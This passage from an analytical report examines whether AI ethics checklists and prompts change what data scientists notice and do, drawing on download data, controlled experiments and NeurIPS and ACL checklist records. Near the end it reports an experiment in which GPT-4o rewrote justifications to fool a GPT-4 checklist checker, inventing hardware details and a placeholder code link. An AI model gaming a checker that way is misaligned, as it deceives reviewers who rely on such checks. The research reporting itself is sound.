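People who install a program normally get the newest version. If most of these downloads came from people starting projects, version 0.3.0 should have far more than the other two, because it had been the newest for about twelve times as long. But the counts are nearly equal, as they would be if automated systems had copied every version. Interest in Deon may instead have peaked in 2020 and then collapsed. In either case, nearly 11,000 downloads doesn't mean that 11,000 projects have used the checklist.

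Even a perfect count of downloads would measure only the first of the five steps. The bank's analyst could install Deon, create ETHICS.md and never open it. A teacher could install it on 30 computers for a single lesson. At least one public project that requires Deon is DrivenData's own material for an ethics workshop (Ecosyste.ms, *drivendataorg / odsc-actionable-ethics*). Download counts can also miss real use, because anyone can copy the 21 questions from the website. *ai ethics*, a public collection, bases most of a new checklist on Deon's, and a team using that version wouldn't need to download Deon.

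The badge is no better as evidence that a team has used the checklist. DrivenData's program prints it at the top of every new list, above 21 empty boxes, so a project can carry the badge before anyone has read the first question.

DrivenData may not know who uses Deon either. *Deon* (2024), the program's entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry of open technology, lists "N/A" for organisations that use Deon. Owners fill in that field themselves, so DrivenData may not keep track of users, or it may never have got round to answering.

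Completed checklists in public code repositories would be more informative. GitHub keeps the history of each file, so a researcher could see whether a team ticked the boxes one at a time over several months or all 21 just before release, and whether a tick beside the fairness item came with any code that compares error rates. Such a sample would have its own bias, because students and hobbyists publish their work far more often than banks do.

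Use of the SEI's checklist and agreement is even harder to trace. None of the six checklist users in the study by Madaio and colleagues had used them. The SEI published them as a document, so a team can print, sign and file the agreement without anyone outside knowing. To find out whether signing matters, a researcher would need access to an organisation where some teams had signed the agreement and similar teams had only the checklist. The researcher could start by asking the signers what they remembered promising.

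## Experiments on whether prompts change what practitioners notice and do

The consultancy manager who used Deon valued the kickoff meetings, but could not know what the team would have done without them. Researchers can test a prompt's effect by giving it to some practitioners, withholding it from similar ones, and comparing the results. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies in their 2026 review. They excluded studies of general software engineering and studies without industry participants, which left out a few experiments on ordinary developers and students. Others have been published since the review's cut-off in August 2025.

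The experimenters tested a code of ethics, a datasheet, reminders, technical advice, stories and a fairness toolkit. Some recorded whether practitioners noticed a problem. Others measured practitioners' decisions by asking what they would do or examining the models they built.

### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of ethics of the ACM, the computing society, on 63 students in a software engineering course, who got extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that it was based on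 strong ethical standards.

Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas, most of which came from questions developers posted on an online forum. In one, a developer with a deadline could copy the company's source code to a personal drive and work from home, or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

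*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites this experiment as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero", but the experiment was too small to show that. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 25 to 30 percentage points or more. McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed an effect the size of the one in the 2025 tax experiment, where the best honesty oath raised compliance by 8.5 points. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one particular action, against 46% of those who didn't, a gap that could easily be chance but could also be a real effect.

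Some of the dilemmas were also too easy to show much of an effect. In one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office, which left little room for the code to change their answers. The control group had also read a statement about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one, and the vague one may already have led participants to answer more ethically.

McNamara and colleagues measured only what participants said they would decide. They described each dilemma and offered two options, so they didn't test whether participants would notice the problem themselves. A bank analyst whose model may treat one ethnic group unfairly isn't given such a description or a pair of options. A code of ethics that doesn't change what people decide about a problem they already know of might still help others notice it.

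The researchers suggested that infamous cases might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. They based this on a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, while the students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. But the researchers hadn't chosen at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics.

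### Reading a datasheet and filling one in

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, directly studied whether engineers notice ethical issues. Twenty-three machine learning engineers, eight of them students, each spent about an hour exploring an unfamiliar set of face images and a problem to solve with it. Boyd chose a problem and a dataset that both raised ethical issues. Some engineers also received a datasheet describing how the images had been collected, what the set contained and what it was suitable for.

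The engineers thought aloud as they worked. Boyd listened for when they first noticed an ethical side to the task, and then for how they worked out the details. Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand what they had found. Mishra (2021), in course slides on the study, adds that all but one of the engineers who received a datasheet opened it. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed mostly ignored their templates, but unlike Boyd's engineers, they were not being paid for an hour of undivided attention.

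This is encouraging evidence about what practitioners notice, though from a small group. It is weaker evidence about checklists, because the engineers got a datasheet that somebody else had completed. They could read the answer to the standard question "Are there any tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" The bank's analyst gets only questions from ETHICS.md. If she doesn't know that her sample of one ethnic group is tiny, she could learn it from a completed datasheet, whereas a checklist item about bias in the data may only prompt her to look.

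The sample also included no Black engineers, and only three of the 23 participants appeared to be women. Boyd cites earlier research in which face analysis software made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. A more varied group might have spotted the problem without a datasheet, which would have made the datasheet look less useful.

People often leave model cards half done. Bhat et al. (2023) built an extension for JupyterLab, a program for writing and running notebooks, that nudges data scientists to complete and update a model card, especially the sections on ethics. The bank's analyst would see the empty section while she still had the model open, rather than the day before the release. But she could satisfy the nudge by adding a sentence about fairness without changing the model, so a fuller model card doesn't show that she noticed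 a problem or made a different decision. Nahar and colleagues also warn that nudges can increase activity at first and sometimes reduce follow-through later.

### Reminders, advice and better data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined what programmers built instead of what they said. About 400 programmers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the sort of personal details found on a job application. Most were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a research university and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average.

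The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups:

- One group got biased training data. According to the trial's registration, also called *Biased Programmers?*, the data mostly covered people who fitted the stereotypes about who is good at maths.
- Another got the same data and a simple reminder that it might be biased.
- Another got the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.
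- The last group got representative data.

Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also entered pairs of applicants who differed only in gender, to see whether the predictions changed. These tests measure programmers' decisions much better than a questionnaire does, because a programmer can give the right answers and still build a biased model.

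Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came from effort, since programmers with good data spent more hours on the task and responded more to the rewards on offer. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly without making them less biased. To see how that is possible, it helps to split the average squared error of a set of predictions into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

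Bias is how far predictions miss in the same direction, and variance is how widely they scatter. Suppose a woman's real score is 250 and two programmers predict 210 and 250. On average they put her 20 points too low, and their mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is 20² + 20² = 800. Two others, who have read the reminder, predict 225 and 235. Their error falls to 20² + 5² = 425, but they still put her 20 points too low on average. If a reminder did this at the bank, the loan model would become more accurate but still underrate the same applicants.

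Programmers who understood the technical paper's advice did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it and ended up with worse models than programmers who had received only the reminder. This suggests that attaching instructions to each item on a checklist may not improve it. The researchers randomly assigned who received the paper, but the programmers who understood it may already have been better at statistics, so their success is hard to attribute to the advice.

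Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. This doesn't contradict Carol Smith's point about the thermostat, because the maths task needed a statistical correction that personal experience of discrimination doesn't teach. But averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's, because two men tended to make the same errors.

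The experiment's main weakness is its setting, because students competing for a grade have no client, no colleagues on the project and no manager who wants to ship. The researchers also saw the programmers' finished predictions but not their reasoning, so they couldn't easily tell who had ignored the reminder and who had taken it seriously but didn't know what to do. The treatment that worked best was representative data, which the bank's analyst can't get because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans.

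### Ordinary and striking stories

Nahar and colleagues concluded from their fieldwork that data scientists needed a reason to care, and tried to give them one through what they call "sticky stories". In one example, a company lets an AI system schedule lift repairs. The system learns that few people use the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours during the annual shareholder meeting.

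The researchers tested such stories on 29 practitioners, most of them non-champions. Each participant used an interactive version of Microsoft's template for assessing the impact of AI to try to list possible harms from a real system of their own, along with remedies. Participants did this twice, in random order, once for unfair allocation of resources and opportunities and once for stereotyping, demeaning or erasing people. They saw no stories during the first task. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones.

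A language model wrote both kinds of story about the participant's own system. It produced the ordinary stories from a single instruction. For the sticky ones, the researchers had it look for people whom developers tend to overlook, rewrite predictable plots, add concrete detail and then pick the most severe results. Because every participant had the template, the experiment compared the two kinds of story and didn't measure the effect of the template itself.

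| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones. The paper's introduction gives the difference in time as tenfold, which these averages don't support. People with sticky stories also listed one more harm each. This increase is larger than it sounds, because participants were listing very few harms to begin with and several had left the first task blank.

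One participant, who worked on code generation, said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it", and spent two minutes on the first task without listing anything. The participant at first found a sticky story "very implausible", but it led them to accept that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

The time participants spent on the task is harder to interpret than the harms they listed, because reading the stories takes time and confusion can also slow people down. Participants could ask for more stories, and one who read five spent 31 minutes on the task. The number of new categories of harm is a better sign that the stories made people think of something different.

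The comparison also had no group that did the second task without stories, so it isn't clear whether ordinary stories helped slightly or not at all. Nobody checked whether the harms that people listed were likely. The stories were fiction, selected for severity, and in a separate test on 15 other systems the researchers' raters judged 89% of sticky stories relevant, against 98% of ordinary ones. A team that has just read about a trapped employee might guard against an unlikely disaster and overlook a dull, common fault such as a gap in error rates. An experimenter could test for this by giving everyone the same system with known flaws.

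The experiment tested what participants noticed and gave only weak evidence about their decisions. Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants and got nine replies. All six from the sticky group reported taking action, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or tightening the checks on data labels. The three from the ordinary group reported vague intentions, no changes or plans they hadn't yet acted on. But people who had changed something had more reason to reply, and nobody verified the changes.

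The stories made little visible difference to the five champions, though five people are too few for a firm conclusion. If the researchers had advertised for people interested in responsible AI, they might have recruited mostly champions and concluded that the stories were useless.

### A paragraph about bias or a toolkit

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, followed data scientists from their first look at the data to the finished model. Emily Wall's research group at Emory University recruited 12 participants, each with at least five years' experience, without telling them that the study concerned responsibility. The researchers describe the study as, to their knowledge, the first controlled experiment on interventions of this kind in responsible data science, although Cowgill and colleagues had tested a reminder on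 far more programmers six years earlier.

Each participant built two models in two sessions of about an hour each, held at least a day apart. One model predicted the risk of bank loans, and the other predicted incomes to help a state decide who should get housing assistance. In the first session, participants had no prompt. In the second, six participants had a short text at the top of their notebook, and the other six had the Aequitas toolkit. For the loan task, the text described the history of discrimination in lending, including a finding that 56% of the female applicants in one study would have received an unfair offer.

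The researchers watched each session and counted how many of 12 responsible practices the participant followed. Some concerned fairness, such as comparing results across groups, and others were good general technique, such as trying several kinds of model. The researchers also measured the fairness of the finished model using the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive predictions that are wrong. They divided the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for the other group. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

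| | Short text: before | Short text: after | Aequitas: before | Aequitas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible practices, out of 12 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Participants who checked the model for bias | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Ratio of false discovery rates | 2.05 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 1.18 |

Twelve experienced data scientists built a model for lending money or allocating housing aid, and without a prompt none of them checked it for bias. One said afterwards, "Normally I would not take fairness into my consideration". This supports Loukides, Mason and Patil's view that people overlook such things, at least when they have an hour and nobody has mentioned fairness. With a one-paragraph prompt, four out of six checked for bias.

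The paragraph's effect on the models was less certain. The improvement in fairness after participants read it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), although Dong and colleagues say in their summary that both prompts improved fairness. With Aequitas, the improvement was large and significant. For example, if 10% of the positive predictions were wrong for the better-off group, about 25% would have been wrong for the disadvantaged group before Aequitas and about 12% with it. Neither prompt significantly affected accuracy, but the researchers note that groups of six were too small to detect a moderate loss. Participants found the work with Aequitas more demanding.

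This experiment covers both noticing and deciding, and suggests that people can do the first without managing the second. After reading the text, most participants looked for bias, but they had to work out for themselves how to measure it and what to do about it.

The design leaves some doubt about how much of the change the prompts caused. The session without a prompt always came first, so everyone had already built one model under observation by the time they saw the text or the toolkit. Practice might well explain why they tried more kinds of model the second time, but it seems much less likely to explain why people who had ignored bias on one day checked for it on another. However, participants could also tell from a text about unfair lending what the researchers hoped to see, and they knew somebody was watching their screen.

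Aequitas had an advantage in the count of practices because one of the 12 was checking the model for bias, which is what the toolkit is for. It also showed participants the kind of numbers that the researchers used to score fairness. Improving such numbers is worthwhile, but in the earlier study by Balayn and colleagues, some toolkit users stopped thinking once the numbers looked acceptable. Dong and colleagues did not test whether their participants would have noticed a harm that Aequitas doesn't measure.

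Several women who read the text said they could relate to the female applicants in it, and that this made them try harder. Cowgill and colleagues had found no sign that female programmers wrote less biased code. Both findings can be true, since effort isn't enough if the task needs a technique the person doesn't know. But the Aequitas group contained no women, so the experiment can't show whether a personal connection and a good tool would work better together.

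### Do specific and timely prompts work better?

Loukides, Mason and Patil expected a checklist to work better than an oath, partly because it is more specific and people see it when they need it. The experiments seem at first to support this. The ACM code, which covers topics from honesty to intellectual property, had no detectable effect, while datasheets, stories about a participant's own system and a toolkit that measured the participant's own model all had some effect.

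But comparisons between the experiments are unreliable because the researchers measured different things in different people. McNamara and colleagues asked for opinions on dilemmas, while Boyd listened for comments on a dataset. If Boyd had given engineers the ACM code instead of a datasheet, they might also have noticed more. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, and their results are more complicated.

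| Experiment | More general prompt | More specific prompt | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | "Strong ethical standards" | The ACM code | No detectable difference |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Reminder that data may be biased | Reminder plus technical advice | The reminder, for most programmers |
| Nahar and colleagues | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories | Sticky stories |
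| Dong and colleagues | Text about bias | Aequitas | Aequitas, though the two groups differed from the start |

Cowgill's technical advice addressed the exact flaw in the data and arrived with the task, but most programmers still got less from it than from a simple reminder. Nahar's ordinary stories concerned the participant's own system and appeared beside the question they were meant to help with, but people skimmed them because they were too bland to hold attention. Raters judged only 2% of the ordinary stories concrete, compared with all of the sticky ones.

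None of these experiments compared an early prompt with a late one. Participants always got the prompt during the task or shortly before it, as with the ACM code, which appeared minutes before the dilemmas. The argument for asking early is still good, but it rests on common sense and practitioners' experience.

A psychological model by B. J. Fogg may explain the pattern better than specificity does. *Behavior Matters* (Dong, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, in which a person acts only with enough motivation, enough ability and a trigger, meaning a cue to act now. Sticky stories mainly add motivation, and Aequitas mainly adds ability. Cowgill's technical advice was meant to add ability, but could do so only for readers who understood it.

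Most checklist items are prompts to act. "Have we tested model results for fairness" may be all an analyst needs if they care about the answer and know how to run the test. It does little for a colleague who thinks fairness has nothing to do with the project, or for one who would like to run the test but doesn't know which groups to compare. This would explain why checklists seem useful to fairness advocates and pointless to many others.

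The theory is loose enough to fit almost any result afterwards, so testing it requires a prediction that could fail. One such prediction is that a checklist item about fairness, linked to a working toolkit, should lead data scientists to change more models than the item or the toolkit alone. If the item and toolkit together did no better than the toolkit alone, that would suggest data scientists with the right tool don't need the reminder. Dong and colleagues recommend combining motivation with tools, but they gave each participant only one of the two.

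### A trial of a checklist

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an ethics checklist. Nahar and colleagues gave all participants the same template and varied the stories. Boyd tested a datasheet with the answers already filled in. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the only checklist was a list of 12 practices that the researchers used for scoring and the participants never saw.

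The easiest way to fill this gap would be to repeat Cowgill's task. Researchers would give every programmer the biased data and randomly assign each one a full checklist (such as Deon's 21 questions), a one-sentence reminder, or no prompt. They could then test whether the checklist reduces bias more than the reminder does, and whether either reduces it compared with no prompt. A few hundred students and freelancers could complete the task in one term.

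That would still leave out the managers and deadlines that, according to so many practitioners, decide what happens. A proper trial would need real teams, working on products that they intend to release. To test whether a checklist works only with organisational backing, it would need four groups:

| | Nobody outside the team can delay the release | A reviewer can delay the release |
|---|---|---|
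| Meeting without a checklist | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Meeting with a checklist | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every team would hold a meeting of the same length at the same stage to discuss what could go wrong with its system. Otherwise, a benefit in the checklist groups might come from the time set aside to talk. Group 2, which the interview studies lacked, would show whether a reviewer alone is enough.

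A company would have to randomly assign all its teams to use the checklist or go without it, including teams with no interest in taking part. The researchers would then count every team in its assigned group, even if it never opened the checklist. Teams that ignore the checklist need to be counted because a checklist that most teams ignore doesn't help the public much, and excluding them would leave the teams that favor it. Assigning whole departments would be better than assigning single teams, because a team without the checklist might get it from colleagues.

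The main measure should be what changed in the system. Researchers could use the code history and release schedule to see whether a team added a comparison of error rates, collected more data, retrained the model, postponed the release or cancelled it. Specialists who don't know which group a team belongs to would judge whether each change dealt with a real problem, because some changes, such as deleting the ethnicity column, can make things worse. The researchers should also run their own tests on every released model. Completed checklists would be worth collecting only to find out at which step the teams that made no changes got stuck.

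The difficulty is size. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of teams needed in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of teams that fix a real problem without and with the checklist. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If the checklist raised the share from 30% to 50%, the researchers would need about 90 teams in each group. If it raised the share only to 40%, they would need about 350.

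Testing whether a checklist works better with a reviewer's backing takes even more teams, because researchers have to compare the checklist's effect with a reviewer to its effect without one. To detect a 20-percentage-point difference between those effects, they would need around 720 teams across the four groups, and more if they assigned whole departments rather than individual teams. Only a very large company, or several companies together, could run that trial. Smaller trials would still be useful if they used the same measures, because researchers could later combine their results.

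A company that already plans to introduce a checklist could learn a lot about its effects for little extra money by randomizing the order in which departments receive it, with perhaps a quarter of them starting every three months. The departments still waiting would serve as the comparison. This would only work if the company kept to the random order instead of starting with its keenest departments, and it wouldn't separate the checklist's effect from the reviewer's unless the company introduced them at different times.

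The company would also have to agree in advance to publish the result. Researchers need to know how many teams found a problem and shipped anyway, but the company's lawyers may not want anyone to record that number.

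## How compulsory checklists are filled in

Companies rarely publish their completed ethics checklists, so the largest public record comes from research conferences, which are the main place to publish in computer science. Several conferences won't consider a paper without a checklist. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has its own list. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including its annual meeting and EMNLP, share another. They cover natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

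### What authors fill in and what reviewers see

The ACL conferences' Responsible NLP Research checklist has 18 questions in five groups, which cover limitations and risks; code, data and models; experiments; human participants; and the use of AI assistants. Every author has to answer the questions on limitations and risks. The other four groups each open with a further question about whether the group applies, such as "Did you run computational experiments?"

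Authors who answer "yes" name the section of the paper that contains the information, and those who answer "no" give a reason or supply what is missing. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for these conferences, tells authors that a "no" with a proper reason is acceptable and isn't grounds for rejection. Authors who systematically omit these section references and reasons face desk rejection, which means rejection without a full review.

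Most of the questions are about what the paper reports. Authors can truthfully answer "yes" to the one on risks, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", by adding a paragraph, without changing the system they built. Wu, Wahle and Mohammad (2025) answered it with "Ethics Statement" in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* attached to their study of how people mention body parts. The instructions require nothing more. The answer tells readers where to look, but they have to read the statement to judge its quality.

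Reviewers see the answers along with the paper. In 2023, ACL told its reviewers to look at the answers before asking the authors questions, and ACL Rolling Review wants reviewers to treat them as one factor in their judgement. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has also asked reviewers to flag blatant misuse, such as answering "yes" to every question, including those that don't apply. Reviewers may have little time to look at the answers. ACL Rolling Review received about 17,000 papers in May 2026 and warns that submissions are growing far faster than its capacity to review them.

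### Authors and product teams

Like the bank's team, these authors have a deadline and something they want to release, and someone outside their team can stop them. ACL Rolling Review advises them to read the checklist as early as possible, because some items, such as approval from an ethics board, belong at the start of a project. But Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024), in *ACL Ready*, note that authors often fill it in at the last moment. Similarly, one of the teams that Nahar and colleagues observed completed its templates afterwards for clients. Many authors are also practitioners. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023), in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, list industry as the second-largest group of authors, after academic faculty.

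In other ways, authors are better placed than the bank's analyst to answer carefully. The analyst can't move Thursday's release, but authors control everything in their paper and can add a missing discussion the same evening. Admitting a gap is also safer for authors, because the organisers have promised not to reject a paper for an explained "no", and no rejected loan applicant will use the answer as evidence in court. Reviewers can check the answers against the paper, while the bank's vice-president sees only ticks. If many authors are careless even under these conditions, product teams are unlikely to be much more careful.

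But authors also have less reason to care about the answers. A better method for parsing sentences may never hurt anyone, while the bank's model will start turning people down as soon as it is deployed. A team may take a question about risk more seriously when it can picture the people affected.

### The EMNLP 2025 forms

EMNLP 2025 published the completed checklist of every paper it accepted. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists from the main track and from Findings, its companion publication. They extracted the responses from the PDFs with software and a language model, then checked 71 papers by hand and found three extraction errors in 2,911 items.

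The 73,922 responses come from 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings. Each paper has 23 responses, one for each of the 18 questions and five group headings. One passage gives the number of papers as 3,124, which must be a misprint, since only 3,214 papers would produce that total. In the main track, 57.8% of the responses were "yes", 11.3% "no" and 30.9% "N/A".

Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. "Dismissed" is too strong, because an author who answers "no" has said only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not that there are none. Only 223 main-track authors, or about 12%, answered "no", so most of the 53% seem to have chosen "N/A". Some may not have answered at all, because a published form can show an unanswered box and the dataset has no category for one.

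"N/A" is sometimes a reasonable answer. ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and a paper on Old Norse verb endings probably wouldn't harm anyone. "N/A" is a poor answer for a paper on guessing people's age from their writing, because the method could help someone profile them. Jinnath and Zhao didn't separate the reasonable uses of "N/A" from the poor ones. To do so, a researcher could give a few hundred of the papers to raters who haven't seen the checklists, and count how often the raters find a foreseeable risk where the authors found none.

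Jinnath and Zhao also looked at the reasons authors gave for answering "no". They examined 2,074 such answers in the main track, excluding those in groups that the authors had said didn't apply. They classed 44.9% of the reasons as inadequate because they were empty or at most ten words long. The rate in Findings was almost the same, 44.6%.

Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that length is a crude measure of a reason's quality. Their appendix gives examples of what authors should write, and the one on software licences, "The artifacts are used with their original license," has eight words, which makes it inadequate by their own measure. Another example, about using AI only to correct grammar, passes with eleven. Empty answers are better evidence of carelessness, since they give no reason at all. There were 213 of them, about one in ten. Authors who answered "no" on risks left the reason empty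 most often, in 17.1% of cases (only about 38 of 223 papers), compared with 3.1% for the question on AI assistants.

Some forms contained contradictory answers. An author might state that the work involved no code, data or models, then answer "yes" to a question about how the paper documents them. Jinnath and Zhao report at least one contradiction in the checklists of 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and 18.1% of Findings papers. Their abstract instead gives a rate of 6% "of all checklists". This report uses the 15.5% because they never explain how they got the 6%, which is too low to be an average of the other two rates.

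A contradiction shows that somebody wasn't reading closely, but the detailed answers may still be right. Most of the papers with contradictions, 171, had one in the group of questions on code, data and models. Nearly all NLP research uses some of these, so the mistake is probably the "no" at the top of the group. The form itself may cause other contradictions. The question about consent covers anyone whose data the authors use, but it is in the group on human annotators and research participants. Authors who studied old forum posts could truthfully say that they had no participants and that they had discussed consent.

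Jinnath and Zhao recommend switching off the detailed questions once an author answers "no" to the first question in a group. This would remove the contradictions without making anyone read more carefully. Readers would also lose one of the few signs of carelessness visible from the form alone.

Jinnath and Zhao treat repeated references to the same section as another bad sign. On average, authors cited each section they used about 2.4 times, and one form had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. This is weak evidence, because ACL Rolling Review tells authors that several answers can point to the same section. More seriously, some authors who answered "yes" on risks pointed to a section that discussed only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao noticed such cases but did not count them, so nobody knows how many of the "yes" answers, which make up well over half of the total,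 are true.

Some authors may not have known, when they filled in the checklist, that their answers would become public. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) is dated 11 June and was written for authors about to "commit" a paper to the conference, a step that comes after reviewers have assessed it. The organisers hoped that publication would make authors think harder, and forms from later conferences will be a fairer test of that.

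### Why "yes" goes with acceptance

The EMNLP 2025 forms all come from accepted papers, so they may leave out the most careless authors. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions, including rejected papers, to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, when the ACL conferences used an older checklist. That checklist covered reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat the work) but not ethics. Authors had to fill it in, but they did not have to include any of the information in their papers.

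Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers whose authors ticked "yes" for everything had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average at each conference. This suggests that the "yes" answers themselves did not get papers accepted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many authors who ticked "yes" throughout did so just to get through the form, and that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklists.

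A better explanation for the trend is that careful researchers both report more and write better papers. The type of paper also affects the answers. Authors in linguistic theory and psycholinguistics marked about a third of the items "N/A", far more than average, because they had few experiments of the kind the list covers. To learn whether the answers themselves sway reviewers, the organisers would have to hide them from a random half of the reviewers.

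Of the submissions, 8.2% had the same answer to every item, mostly "yes". Such forms seem to have become rarer. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) found only 23 all-"yes" checklists among 1,975 papers accepted at ACL 2023, which had a newer list and published the answers. But it covered only accepted papers, so part of the drop may be because reviewers rejected other papers with such forms.

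Magnusson and colleagues also compared the answers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found that authors now reported eight out of ten items more often. This is the closest thing to evidence that the checklist changed what researchers write. But the 2018 figures come from other researchers' reading of the papers, while the later ones come from authors' own answers, which tend to be generous. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of authors stated that their code was available, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked. If the gains were real, they came all at once, since the answers hardly changed over the four conferences, which spanned about a year.

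At the two conferences that surveyed reviewers, 17% of respondents found the checklist answers very useful for evaluating a paper, 60% found them somewhat useful and 23% found them not useful.

### A language model that checks the answers

NeurIPS desk-rejects any paper without its checklist, which in 2024 had 15 questions. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "NA" and added a justification. About a third of the questions concerned ethics, including the paper's effects on society, safeguards against misuse and the treatment of human participants. One was whether the research conformed "in every respect" with the conference's code of ethics. Few authors are likely to answer "no" to that, so a "yes" carries little information.

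A language model can check every justification on thousands of forms, which reviewers can't do. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors such a checker before the 2024 deadline (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). For each question, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the whole paper, the answer and the justification, and had it write comments and a score. Only the paper's authors saw the results. Volunteers submitted 184 papers, some more than once.

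About 70% of the 63 authors who completed the follow-up survey found the comments useful, and a similar share planned to change something. The changes were mostly to the form. Of the 35 responses that described a change, 14 were about improving the justifications and only six were about adding details of experiments, data or computing to the paper. Authors resubmitted 40 papers, and more than half of the justifications they had changed at least doubled in length. The researchers compared the forms but not the papers, so they couldn't tell whether the longer answers reflected better research or better form-filling.

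The checker also gave every submission "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. An author with one real problem would have had trouble picking it out. The most common complaint was inaccuracy. For example, the model treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of how the authors had run it.

The checker was least reliable on the question about the code of ethics. When the researchers ran it several times on the same papers, scores on 14 of the questions varied significantly less between runs than between papers. On the code of ethics question, scores varied about as much between runs as between papers, so an author's score depended partly on chance.

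Goldberg and colleagues then tried to fool the checker by having another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications up to three times based on the checker's comments, without changing the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewritten justifications included a made-up description of the computer hardware and a placeholder web address for the code, and the checker accepted both.

Both models are now old, and a current checker could open the link and find nothing there. But the cheat would also have a better model, and the checker couldn't use this method to test a vague assurance that the authors have considered the social effects of their work. The trial's result also matters for companies. If the bank had a model grade each ETHICS.md, the loan team could raise its grade without changing the loan model.

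### Forms that a model can draft

Galarnyk and colleagues built ConfReady, a tool that drafts authors' answers to the ACL checklist from an uploaded paper. The tool finds the passages relevant to each question, and a language model answers "yes" with a section or "no" with a reason. The model can only cite sections that exist. Authors must check the answers before they export the form, and must answer the questions about their use of AI assistants themselves.

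On 93 long papers from ACL 2023, the models' draft answers agreed with the authors' answers between 73% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and set-up. Agreement isn't quite a measure of accuracy, because the authors could be wrong. It was lowest on a question that asked for three things: the size of the model, the amount of computing and the equipment. The models often answered "no" unless the paper gave all three, while authors tended to answer "yes" and cite a section without explaining which of the three it contained. In these cases, the model's answer may have been more accurate.

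A drafted form can therefore be a good index to a paper, perhaps better than one a tired author would write. But ACL Rolling Review also intends the checklist as a "point of reflection", and readers can't tell from the form whether the author reflected on anything. An author who runs ConfReady a month before the deadline, sees that the paper doesn't discuss risks, and spends a week thinking about them could submit a form that looks the same as one exported unread.

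A long, specific answer used to be some evidence that its author had thought about the question, but it is much weaker evidence now that tools can generate one. Jinnath and Zhao's proposed minimum word count would have made careless authors do a little work in 2020, but today it would mostly lead them to generate longer text. A short, clumsy reason may even be better evidence than a long one that a person wrote it.

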